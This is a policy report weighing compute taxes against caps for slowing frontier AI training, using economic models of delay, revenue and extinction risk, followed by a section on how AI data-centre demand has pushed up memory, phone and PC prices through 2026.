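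advantage of a tax over a cap = s²(B'' + C'') ÷ (2C''²)

A positive result favours a tax and a negative one favours a cap.

For example, let C'' = 1, and suppose AI turns out to be more valuable than the regulator expected, so that each unit of compute costs $1 more to give up. Under a cap, developers still forgo the planned amount. Under a tax, they forgo one unit less, because paying the tax on that unit is now cheaper than doing without it. On average, the unit is worth 50 cents more than the tax to them. Whether society gains depends on how much harm it does:

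- If B'' = -0.2, the harm from that unit is only 10 cents more than the tax. Society gains 40 cents by letting developers use it, so a tax is better.
- If B'' = -5, the harm is $2.50 more than the tax. Society loses $2, so a cap is better.

The formula gives the same answers, 0.4 and -2, when s² = 1. It also shows that choosing a tax by mistake can be much worse than choosing a cap by mistake. With C'' = 1, a tax can never beat a cap by more than half of s², but there is no limit to how much worse it can do. Weitzman thought that planners who were unsure about both curves would often prefer quantities for this reason. His extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring disastrously few planes, so it is safer to order the right number even if some operators are expensive.

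### Does the harm rise smoothly or jump?

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* sets out a scheme based on similar reasoning, with hard limits for dangers that may appear suddenly and a tax for harms that grow gradually. If every model above a certain size were catastrophic, slightly too much compute would do enormous damage, as in the case where B'' = -5.

This argument is strongest when the regulator knows where the danger begins. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Each extra FLOP in that range then adds the same amount of expected harm, so B'' is zero and Weitzman's rule favours a tax, even though the catastrophe itself would be sudden. Since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, the possibility of a sudden catastrophe isn't enough to determine whether a cap or a tax is better.

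A footnote in Weitzman's paper may contain a better argument for a cap. The simple formula assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. For AI they are probably related, because a breakthrough that makes models more useful makes restraint more expensive and may also make the models more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would respond by using more compute just when the regulator would want them to use less. If the regulator is equally uncertain about marginal harm and marginal cost, a correlation above 0.4 between the two is enough to reverse the result in the first example and favour a cap.

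A tax has a further advantage when there are many independent producers. Those that can cut back cheaply do so, and the others pay, without the regulator needing to know which is which. This matters less at the frontier, where a handful of companies use similar methods. Calero adds that the companies willing to pay most for compute may also be the ones that pose the greatest risk.

The rule may also apply when several governments regulate a shared harm. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), which Weitzman co-wrote, finds that each government should choose its instrument by comparing its own two slopes, so the United States might sensibly tax compute while China capped it. But the result assumes that surprises in one country are independent of those in another, and an AI breakthrough would change costs in both.

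### How long a tax would delay a training run

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose a tax doubles the price of compute and developers spend as much money as they would have without it. Each run is then half as large as it would have been, so developers reach any given size about five months late. After that, their runs go on doubling every five months as before. In general:

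delay in years = log(price with tax ÷ price without tax) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Better training methods shorten the delay in reaching a given capability. The last column below assumes that they cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year and that the tax doesn't slow their improvement.

| Tax | Delay to a given size of run | Delay to a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 months | 3 months |
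| 300% | 10 months | 6 months |
| 900% | 17 months | 10 months |

The tax would have to keep rising to lower the growth rate of training compute. If it doubled the price of compute after one year, quadrupled it after two and so on, training compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. A run 25 times the size of today's largest would then take three and a half years to reach instead of two, and the tax would exceed 1,000% by that point.

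A fixed charge per FLOP would rise as a percentage of the price of compute without any new law, because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. A charge of $139 million per 10^26 FLOP would double the cost of the run in the earlier example. If rental prices fell in line with chip costs, the same compute would cost about $42 million after three years, and the unchanged charge would equal a tax of about 330%. Developers could still train larger models by spending more, but the total price of a FLOP could never fall below the charge.

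These delays would be shorter if developers increased their budgets to make up for the tax, and longer if lower profits made it harder to raise money. They would also depend on what the tax covers. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a tax that doubled the price of final runs alone would have increased that spending by only about 10%. The company could have paid for that by cutting its other research by about 11%.

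### Why carbon is an imperfect model

Many economists favour a carbon tax because the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide is almost constant over a few years. Carbon dioxide does its damage by building up in the atmosphere, where even several years' emissions are a small fraction of the total. Weitzman (2018) explains why near-constant harm favours a tax in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. This reason doesn't carry over to AI, because training compute grows much faster. If the world's total grew fivefold a year, the latest year would account for about 80% of all the training compute ever used.

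Equal amounts of compute can carry very different risks, unlike tonnes of carbon, which do the same damage whoever emits them. The first company to reach a dangerous capability probably adds more risk than those that follow, because it runs a kind of model that nobody has studied and shows its rivals what is possible. A flat tax per FLOP would charge the fifth company to train at that scale as much as the first. A government could reduce this problem by taxing only runs that approach or exceed the largest so far. Followers can still add risk, for example by releasing a model that anyone can download, so they shouldn't necessarily be exempt.

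These differences are a particular problem for cap-and-trade, in which a government issues a fixed number of permits and lets companies buy and sell them. Suppose ten companies each have permits for 10^26 FLOP. If one buys the other nine's permits, total compute stays the same, but that company can now train a model with 10^27 FLOP. A company allowed to save its permits for several years could do something similar on its own. Calero therefore considers cap-and-trade a poor fit for AI.

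Economic theory gives some support to this view. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can work better than tradable permits when the things being regulated aren't perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rules reflect the expected difference in harm. In Weitzman's 2018 model, either a fixed tax or a fixed cap always does better than permits that companies can save or borrow.

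### What should the charge cover?

A tax on all compute would also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing developers who divide their compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here A and B are constants, and safety is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. A higher θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α = β = 0.5 and developers respond to a tax by halving their compute for both safety and capabilities. If θ = 2, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%, because the benefit of building weaker systems, which are easier to make safe, outweighs the loss of safety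 compute. If θ = 0.5, the odds fall by 16%. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. A government could avoid depending on θ by taxing only work on capabilities, but auditors would then have to separate that work from safety research.

Some recent proposals would leave training alone. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for inference, because they fear that a cap on all compute would harm research. They want to make AI more energy-efficient, reduce emissions and give smaller companies something to sell. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP values the results at -1/x^k, so more compute always helps but by less and less. It pays a for each FLOP and chooses:

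x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

If an allowance for one FLOP sells for b, a company that uses it gives up that income, so it behaves as if it paid a + b. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute without the scheme and about 7 when b is also 0.01. Doubling the effective price therefore cuts use by only 29%, and a tax that doubled the price would have the same effect. If demand for training compute responded to price the same way, such a tax would delay a given size of run by about two and a half months instead of five.

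The scheme might do less than this calculation suggests. The government would give each company free allowances in proportion to the FLOP it uses, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP. A company that used more compute could therefore receive more allowances later, and the total number of allowances could grow with the industry. The scheme could reward energy efficiency, but it wouldn't reliably limit compute.

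*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on what models produce. At a rate of 10%, the provider would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses. Its main purposes are to replace revenue from wage taxes if AI takes over people's jobs, and to let countries without their own AI companies collect some of the new tax.

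They accept that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit, since companies can misreport token counts and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. But if a model can do the same job with half the FLOP, a FLOP tax raises half as much revenue even though the job displaces just as much human work. A token tax would still raise the same amount.

A tax on FLOP is a more direct way to slow frontier training than a tax on tokens. A token tax would affect training only by reducing the revenue that pays for it, and would miss both models that a company uses only internally and companies that run a downloaded open model on their own chips. Calero points out that open models also limit how high a token tax could go, because customers would switch to them if it were too high.

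Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may be appropriate for addressing the risks of very large models. They think thresholds based on training compute would be brittle, because companies would reorganise their work to stay just below them. A profits tax could pay for oversight, but it wouldn't charge a company more for riskier work. It might also collect nothing from a company that was growing quickly at a loss, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026.

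Their survey also considers a sales tax on data-centre compute, which would cover both training and inference. Companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, so the government would need to tax each unit of compute a company used, including on its own chips. Any tax has a political advantage over a cap in the United States, because special budget rules let Congress pass major tax bills by a simple majority. Tax authorities already have auditors and legal powers, but would need new ways to measure compute.

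Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention another option, in which a developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. This would tie the payment to harm instead of FLOP. But it would be a poor safeguard against an irreversible catastrophe, because forfeiting the deposit afterwards would help nobody.

### Using both

A government can use both a cap and a tax. Weitzman notes that a well-designed combination of price and quantity limits does at least as well as either alone, because a regulator could always set it to work like a pure tax or a pure cap. Calero combines a hard cap with a rising tax on research compute below it. The cap still limits how much compute developers can use if the regulator sets the tax too low, and the tax still gives them a reason to use less if the cap is too high.

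For frontier training, the cap would have to provide most of the protection against sudden dangers, since a tax at a fixed percentage would delay a run of any given size by only a few months. The tax would be more useful for harms that grow gradually and for finding out what restraint costs. If developers bought nearly as much compute after its price doubled, the regulator would learn that they valued it at more than twice the old price, and could use that when setting the cap.

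## What do economists object to, and how do supporters reply?

A tax on compute became a serious proposal in US politics in 2026, though mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Its best-known supporters want to slow the loss of jobs to AI, or to raise money for people who lose them. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that economists, investors and campaigners were taking the idea seriously. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that six months earlier people had discussed it "only in very select circles", according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of the article. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate and longtime supporter of universal basic income, wants the revenue to go directly to ordinary people. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the newspaper that such a tax was a "sensible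 policy lever" for slowing automation.

Bills in Congress have similar aims. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would collect a one-time tax from large AI companies in shares and put them in a public fund (Faivre and Cen). Another would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The reasons for such taxes listed in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) include revenue, the burdens data centres place on their neighbours, layoffs and corporate power, but not slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

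Several of the loudest critics are think tanks whose opposition is unsurprising. The Cato Institute and the Reason Foundation are libertarian and generally favour low taxes and little regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) favours light regulation of technology, along with public support for innovation. Korinek's opposition is more telling, because he takes the threat to jobs seriously and still advises against taxing the compute that businesses use, at least for now.

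Much of the argument is about whether AI will destroy jobs at all. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, conclude that any fixed policy is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson would first change the tax system, which taxes a company with 1,000 workers more than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. These are good reasons to hesitate over a tax meant to protect jobs, but they have little bearing on a limit meant to prevent catastrophes. Taxing workers and machines equally, for example, would do almost nothing to single out frontier training.

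### Why economists dislike taxes on inputs

The main theoretical objection comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government should not tax the inputs businesses buy from one another, however much revenue it needs, if it can tax everything consumers buy at any rate and can tax away pure profits.

Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of compute or $120 of human work. A 30% tax raises the cost of the compute to $130, so the company hires people instead. The job now uses $20 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without changing how the company made it.

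Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* applies this result to compute. They would tax AI services when consumers buy them and leave business use untaxed. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, a shorter version of their argument, compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Cato, 2026) adds that the cost would build up as one company's taxed output became another's input.

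The result has an exception when compute harms outsiders. If the $100 of compute also causes $30 of expected harm to other people, its full cost is $130. The tax then saves society $10 by moving the company to the $120 method. This is the usual argument for a Pigouvian tax, and Korinek and Lockwood accept it. They state in a footnote that they leave existential risk out of their analysis. Their paper is good evidence against taxing compute for revenue, but it doesn't settle whether to tax it for safety.

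In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht suggests that compute may benefit outsiders, since chip makers learn to produce more cheaply as they sell more, and one company's use of AI gives others ideas. If those benefits were larger than the harms, the right policy would be a subsidy. But he distrusts such arguments in general, because people can use them to assert that AI is wonderful or deadly, and he admits that Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from its own learning. The benefits and harms could also both be real. The benefits he describes come from widespread use, while supporters of limits worry most about the largest models, so a government could subsidise ordinary computing and still charge for frontier training.

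Johnson's position also has some theoretical support. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxing technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile if helping those workers through the ordinary tax system is costly. The tax encourages companies to develop tools that make workers more productive, but it stops working once AI has made most human labour nearly worthless.

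### Useful applications

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that a compute tax would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. This is a strong objection to a tax on all compute, but supporters of safety limits can reply that their limits would restrict only large training runs. The cap of 10^25 FLOP proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, would allow any forecasting model trained with less compute, and would let companies run existing models as much as they liked.

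The narrower rule can protect today's AI applications, but it would still delay some future ones. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes AI as a foundational technology that leads to countless further inventions. A better general-purpose model might help with drug discovery and engineering in ways nobody has planned, and a limit on frontier training would delay those benefits along with the model's dangers.

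Albrecht also doubts that lawmakers could define taxable compute. The same kind of chip can train a language model or render a video game, and every exemption would attract lobbyists. A high threshold for a single training run avoids most of these cases, but a tax on research compute would require officials to separate research from everything else a large data centre does.

### Would development move abroad?

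ITIF argues that a US tax would do little to slow AI worldwide and would mainly send investment abroad. It says Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates are already attracting data centres. Restrepo and Michel share this worry. Faivre and Cen, who are sympathetic to AI taxes, accept that some activity would leave.

Training is easier to move abroad than most industries, because the cluster doesn't have to be near its users and developers can send the finished model over the internet. If a US tax doubled the price of the $139 million training run described earlier, the run would cost $278 million at home. Even if foreign computing cost 50% more than the untaxed US price, the developer could train abroad for $209 million and save $69 million.

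The US government could close part of this gap by taxing American developers on all the compute they use, wherever it is. To avoid the tax, developers would then have to move the company as well as the chips. The government also has some power over foreign data centres through its export controls. But the wider such rules reach, the more they depend on other governments' cooperation.

ITIF's warnings about relocation and lost productivity are also in tension. If developers could easily train equally good models in Mexico, American businesses could buy access to them and would lose little productivity, though the United States would still lose investment and some of its control over how safely companies develop AI. If moving were difficult, fewer developers would leave, but the tax would slow down those that stayed.

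That loss of control matters more for safety than for jobs, because a dangerous model can harm people in every country. The Chinese evidence suggests that developers with far less compute can come within months of the leaders. Relocation is therefore a serious objection to a long American limit, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China and the other countries that can host large clusters. Most proposals for strict caps call for such an agreement, though it would be hard to reach. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares it to controlling nuclear weapons and thinks that containing AI may be harder.

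### Incumbents, universities and start-ups

Higher costs could also protect the companies already in the lead. ITIF expects smaller businesses to be the first to give up on AI if it becomes more expensive. University laboratories and start-ups that train their own models would have the same problem. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a university laboratory with $10 million can afford a training run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A 100% tax would halve the size of that run, and the laboratory has no customers to pass the cost on to.

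An allowance would largely solve this. If the first 10^25 FLOP of each run were untaxed, the laboratory would pay nothing, while a developer training with 10^26 FLOP would pay tax on 90% of its run. Faivre and Cen add that small companies already know how to file taxes, whereas new AI regulations may force them to hire compliance staff.

A strict cap protects incumbents, and no allowance for small developers can fix that. Under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company that had already trained a model with a hundred times as much compute could keep selling it, but no newcomer could legally train a rival of the same size. The government could tax the extra profit, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that taxing returns above what is needed to attract investment doesn't distort production. But the tax would only redistribute the money, and customers would still have few suppliers.

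A cap near the current frontier would have nearly the opposite effect. The leaders would have to stop increasing the size of their training runs, and smaller developers would catch up if they could afford runs of the permitted size.

### Slowing AI or raising money

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel argue that the two aims of AI taxes, slowing AI and raising money, conflict because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax. If a tax raises a lot of money, it is probably doing little to slow AI. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

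How much the aims conflict depends on the price elasticity of demand. If it is constant and sellers don't cut their prices:

revenue ÷ spending before the tax = tax rate × (1 + tax rate)^(−elasticity)

| Elasticity | Compute still bought after a 100% tax | Revenue from a 100% tax | Compute still bought after a 300% tax | Revenue from a 300% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 150% |
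| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 19% |

Revenue here is a percentage of what buyers spent on compute before the tax. In the bottom row, raising the tax from 100% to 300% slows AI further but brings in less money, as Gordon and Patel suggest. In the other rows, the higher tax slows AI further and also brings in more money. Demand is probably more elastic in the long run, because developers have time to move abroad or find methods that need less compute, so the conflict between slowing AI and raising revenue is likely to grow.

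Critics also doubt that a tax would raise enough money. Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for 2027, and points out that even if a 100% tax on that spending changed no one's behaviour, it wouldn't cover the federal deficit. Korinek expects a compute tax to raise too little to make much difference.

Safety research would cost far less than a basic income for everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. For the United States, 1% is about $310 billion. With an elasticity of 1, a 30% tax on $1.4 trillion of spending would raise about $320 billion, though no single country could tax all of that spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025)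 puts current spending on AI safety at close to 0% of world GDP, so even a small part of the tax revenue would be a large increase.

A government that taxed frontier training only to slow it down wouldn't need the revenue. If the tax were so high that nobody trained a model above the threshold, it would raise no money but still achieve its purpose.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Most of these objections stem from the worry that slower AI means slower growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares that loss with the risk of extinction. In one of his models, AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% but first carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk that society should accept.

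The answer depends heavily on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, but when it is 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
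|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because a person values avoiding death from cancer about as much as avoiding death from an AI catastrophe.

Small changes in the risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler model with γ at 1, Jones lets society choose how many years to run a dangerous AI that raises growth to 10%. The best choice is to run it for 40 years if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, but never to start if the risk is 2%. In the 40-year case, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

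Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year, yet they find it worth developing only if the one-off risk is below 0.28%. Reasonable-looking models give limits anywhere from 0.28% to 57%, so a government can use them to see which assumptions matter but not to decide whether to go ahead.

Both models also compare building the AI with never building it, whereas compute limits would delay it. Jones notes that waiting may be best while society can still reduce the risk.

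### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Waiting is the subject of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when:

yearly gain > chance that it is harmful × yearly rate of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss

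The chance that the technology is harmful falls with each year without a disaster. Suppose it starts at 20%, and a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten quiet years the chance is about 8%, and after twenty it is about 3%, so it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. The damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage.

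This supports slowing AI down, but gives only limited support to a general compute tax. In the model, taxes generally have to be set separately for each sector to produce the best result. If separate taxes are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Such a ban would spare weather forecasting, as Restrepo wants, but it would be less useful against an AI model that was dangerous before anyone used it commercially.

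The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by studying and using advanced systems, they would learn much less during a halt. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, faster adoption could even be safer, because people would discover problems sooner. A slowly rising cap like Calero's would let researchers keep learning from new models.

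### What a year's delay is worth

Jones's method can also give a rough value for delay. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person (1% of $10 million), which is more than annual US output per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

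The benefit of a delay to each person is:

$10 million × risk of catastrophe × share of that risk the delay removes

A year's delay has two costs, and the first is slower growth. In Jones's model with γ at 2, all the extra growth from AI is worth as much as avoiding a 4.9% risk of death. Waiting a year loses about 4% of that gain, half because later benefits count for less and half because people would be slightly richer by then anyway. The loss is therefore equivalent to a risk of death of about 0.2% (4.9% × 4%), or roughly $20,000 a person. With γ near 1, it would be about $70,000.

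Delaying AI would also lose lives that faster medical progress would have saved. If AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, waiting a year exposes each person to an extra 0.5% risk of death, a loss valued at $50,000. The table uses γ = 2.

| Risk of catastrophe | Share removed by a year's delay | Benefit per person | Net value without medical gains | Net value if AI would halve the death rate |
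|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | half | $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$65,000 |
| 1% | a tenth | $10,000 | −$10,000 | −$60,000 |
| 1% | half | $50,000 | +$30,000 | −$20,000 |
| 1% | all | $100,000 | +$80,000 | +$30,000 |
| 10% | a tenth | $100,000 | +$80,000 | +$30,000 |

The estimate of the medical cost is probably too high. The $10 million figure is for someone with about 40 years left to live, while most of the people whom better medicine would save are older. Existing models could also keep speeding up medical research under a cap on training. The table also omits the benefit of preventing extinction to future generations, who would otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving future people special weight.

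The share of the risk that a delay removes matters as much as the risk itself, and nobody has measured that share. Jones finds that the best amount to spend on safety similarly depends on how much of the risk the money can remove. If the risk is 1%, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years when money can remove at most half of the risk, and 5.9% when it can remove at most a fifth. In about a third of his 10 million simulations, the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

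Suppose safety research would remove a twentieth of the existential risk from AI each year, eliminating it after twenty years. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if the risk were above 4%, or above 14% if AI would halve the death rate. In a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both estimates lie between the two thresholds, so on these assumptions the case for delay depends on how much AI would improve medicine, and how soon.

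If a limit in one country only meant that a developer elsewhere built the same model at the same time, it would remove almost none of the risk, and the delay would not be worthwhile however large the risk was. If that developer were also less careful, the limit would increase the risk, and a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against it.

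## How has AI demand raised the price of consumer hardware?

Builders of AI data centres are buying so much memory that phones, PCs and games consoles have become more expensive. IDC, a market research firm, expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7% from 2025, and $682 in 2027 (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*).

### How the shortage reaches consumers

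Manufacturers make DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs, graphics cards and servers, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Three companies produce most of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 38% of the world's DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). China's CXMT had 9%.

Memory makers can use the same wafers for phone memory, server memory or HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI chips. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls this a zero-sum game, because a wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia chip can't be used to make memory for a mid-range phone.

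HBM also yields less memory per wafer than DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation, needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. At that ratio, switching wafers that would have produced 300 gigabytes of DDR5 yields about 100 gigabytes of HBM, reducing the world's memory supply by about 200 gigabytes.

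AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary memory. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, rely heavily on general-purpose processors. Counterpoint finds that AI data centres used to have four AI chips for each of these processors and now have two, and it expects the ratio to approach one. Each processor socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, which is nearly three times as much as in the previous generation and enough for about 190 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

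HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DDR memory grew 500% in a year, and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, grew almost 400%. Much of the demand behind this growth comes from running AI models rather than training them, which could reduce how far a limit on training would bring prices down.

Ordinary memory may have become a more profitable use of a wafer than HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that in October 2026 a Counterpoint analyst put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit and HBM4, the successor to HBM3E, on its way to $4. If HBM4 also takes three times as many wafers per bit, a wafer of it would bring in a third less revenue than a wafer of ordinary memory. Manufacturers would then have a reason to switch some wafers back to ordinary memory, but phone makers would still have to outbid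 server makers for it.

The largest buyers reserve their memory years ahead. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) describes three- to five-year contracts that commit 50% to 70% of a manufacturer's output to between 5 and 16 customers. Samsung plans to put 60% to 70% of its capacity into long-term contracts. As of September, Micron's 16 agreements covered only a fifth of its DRAM. IDC estimates that multi-year agreements and committed AI orders take about half of the industry's available capacity.

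These contracts shift any shortage onto buyers who don't have one. If the contracts cover half of supply, a shortfall equal to 5% of total output becomes a 10% shortfall for those buyers. Manufacturers can't fill the gap quickly. Counterpoint expects most of the big new factories to open only in 2028.

Phone and PC makers bid against one another, and against data centre operators, for a supply of memory that can grow only slowly. The chief executive of Qualcomm, which designs phone processors, said in early 2026 that the availability of memory would determine how many phones the industry could sell (China Daily, 2026). Samsung, which makes both memory and phones, had a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter, while its mobile and network division made a loss.

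### From mid-2025 to December 2026

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, rose in price first. By mid-2025 the benchmark price of one common flash chip had been rising for about half a year, and it kept rising every month until September 2026. DRAM prices rose later, and in September 2025 a PC builder could still buy a 64-gigabyte DRAM kit for $240.

On 3 December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and drives to consumers under its Crucial brand, with shipments ending in February 2026. It wanted to keep more of its supply for larger customers in markets that were growing faster because of AI data centres. Micron continued to supply phone and PC makers, so the change mainly affected people who build or upgrade their own computers.

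Later that month, IDC warned that phone shipments might fall by up to 5.2% in 2026 and average prices might rise by up to 8%. Lenovo, Dell, HP and other PC makers were already planning price increases of 15% to 20%. By February, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) had found the outlook worse than IDC's most pessimistic scenario. IDC now expected phone shipments to fall 12.9%, and Popal and Jeronimo (2026) forecast an average price of $523.

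Memory prices kept rising through the spring. Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter alone, and average flash prices rose 63%. On 1 August Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150, saying that their memory and storage cost more than 2.5 times as much as before. Sony, Nintendo, Apple and Amazon also raised prices on some of their devices. Later in August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) lowered IDC's forecast again.

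Sales fell most in the third quarter of 2026. Phone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier to 255.3 million, the steepest drop IDC has recorded in any quarter, according to its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). PC shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million.

IDC's forecasts for phones in 2026 changed a great deal in a year:

| Date of forecast | Change in 2026 shipments | Change in average price | Source |
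|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (two scenarios) | −2.9% or −5.2% | +3–5% or +6–8% | IDC |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | IDC; Popal and Jeronimo |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6% | Popal and colleagues |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7% | Baburajan |

The small improvement in December probably doesn't mean that the shortage is easing. In October, IDC noticed that some phone makers were raising production before supplies tightened in 2027, and in December it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. It now expects phone sales to fall by 12.6% that year, after predicting in February that they would grow by 1.9%. Since its forecast changed this much in ten months, IDC's figures for 2027 and 2028 are a better guide to whether sales will rise or fall than to how much.

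### Contract prices and shop prices

Memory has several prices, and they don't move together. Large device makers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with manufacturers to cover a month, a quarter or longer. Traders and smaller companies buy spare chips at spot prices, which can change daily. Consumers pay shop prices for finished kits and drives, which also depend on retailers' stocks and margins.

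TechRadar gives contract prices for a common DDR5 chip, and Burke and colleagues collected shop prices from samples of product listings.

| Product | Kind of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | Contract | October 2025 to September 2026 | $8.70 to $48 (+452%) |
| 32 GB DDR5 kit | Shop | September 2025 to September 2026 | +363% |
| 32 GB DDR4 kit (older type) | Shop | September 2025 to September 2026 | +294% |
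| 64 GB DDR5-6000 kit | Shop | September 2025 to September 2026 | $240 to $1,300–1,400 |
| 2 TB solid-state drive, NVMe | Shop | September 2025 to September 2026 | +137% |
| 2 TB solid-state drive, SATA | Shop | September 2025 to September 2026 | +183% |

Comparing these prices directly can be misleading. A 64-gigabyte kit contains 32 of the DDR5 chips in the first row. At September's contract price, those chips would cost $1,536, more than the finished kit cost in a shop. Retailers may have been selling older stock, in which case shop prices had further to rise, or the companies that assemble kits may pay less than the contract price.

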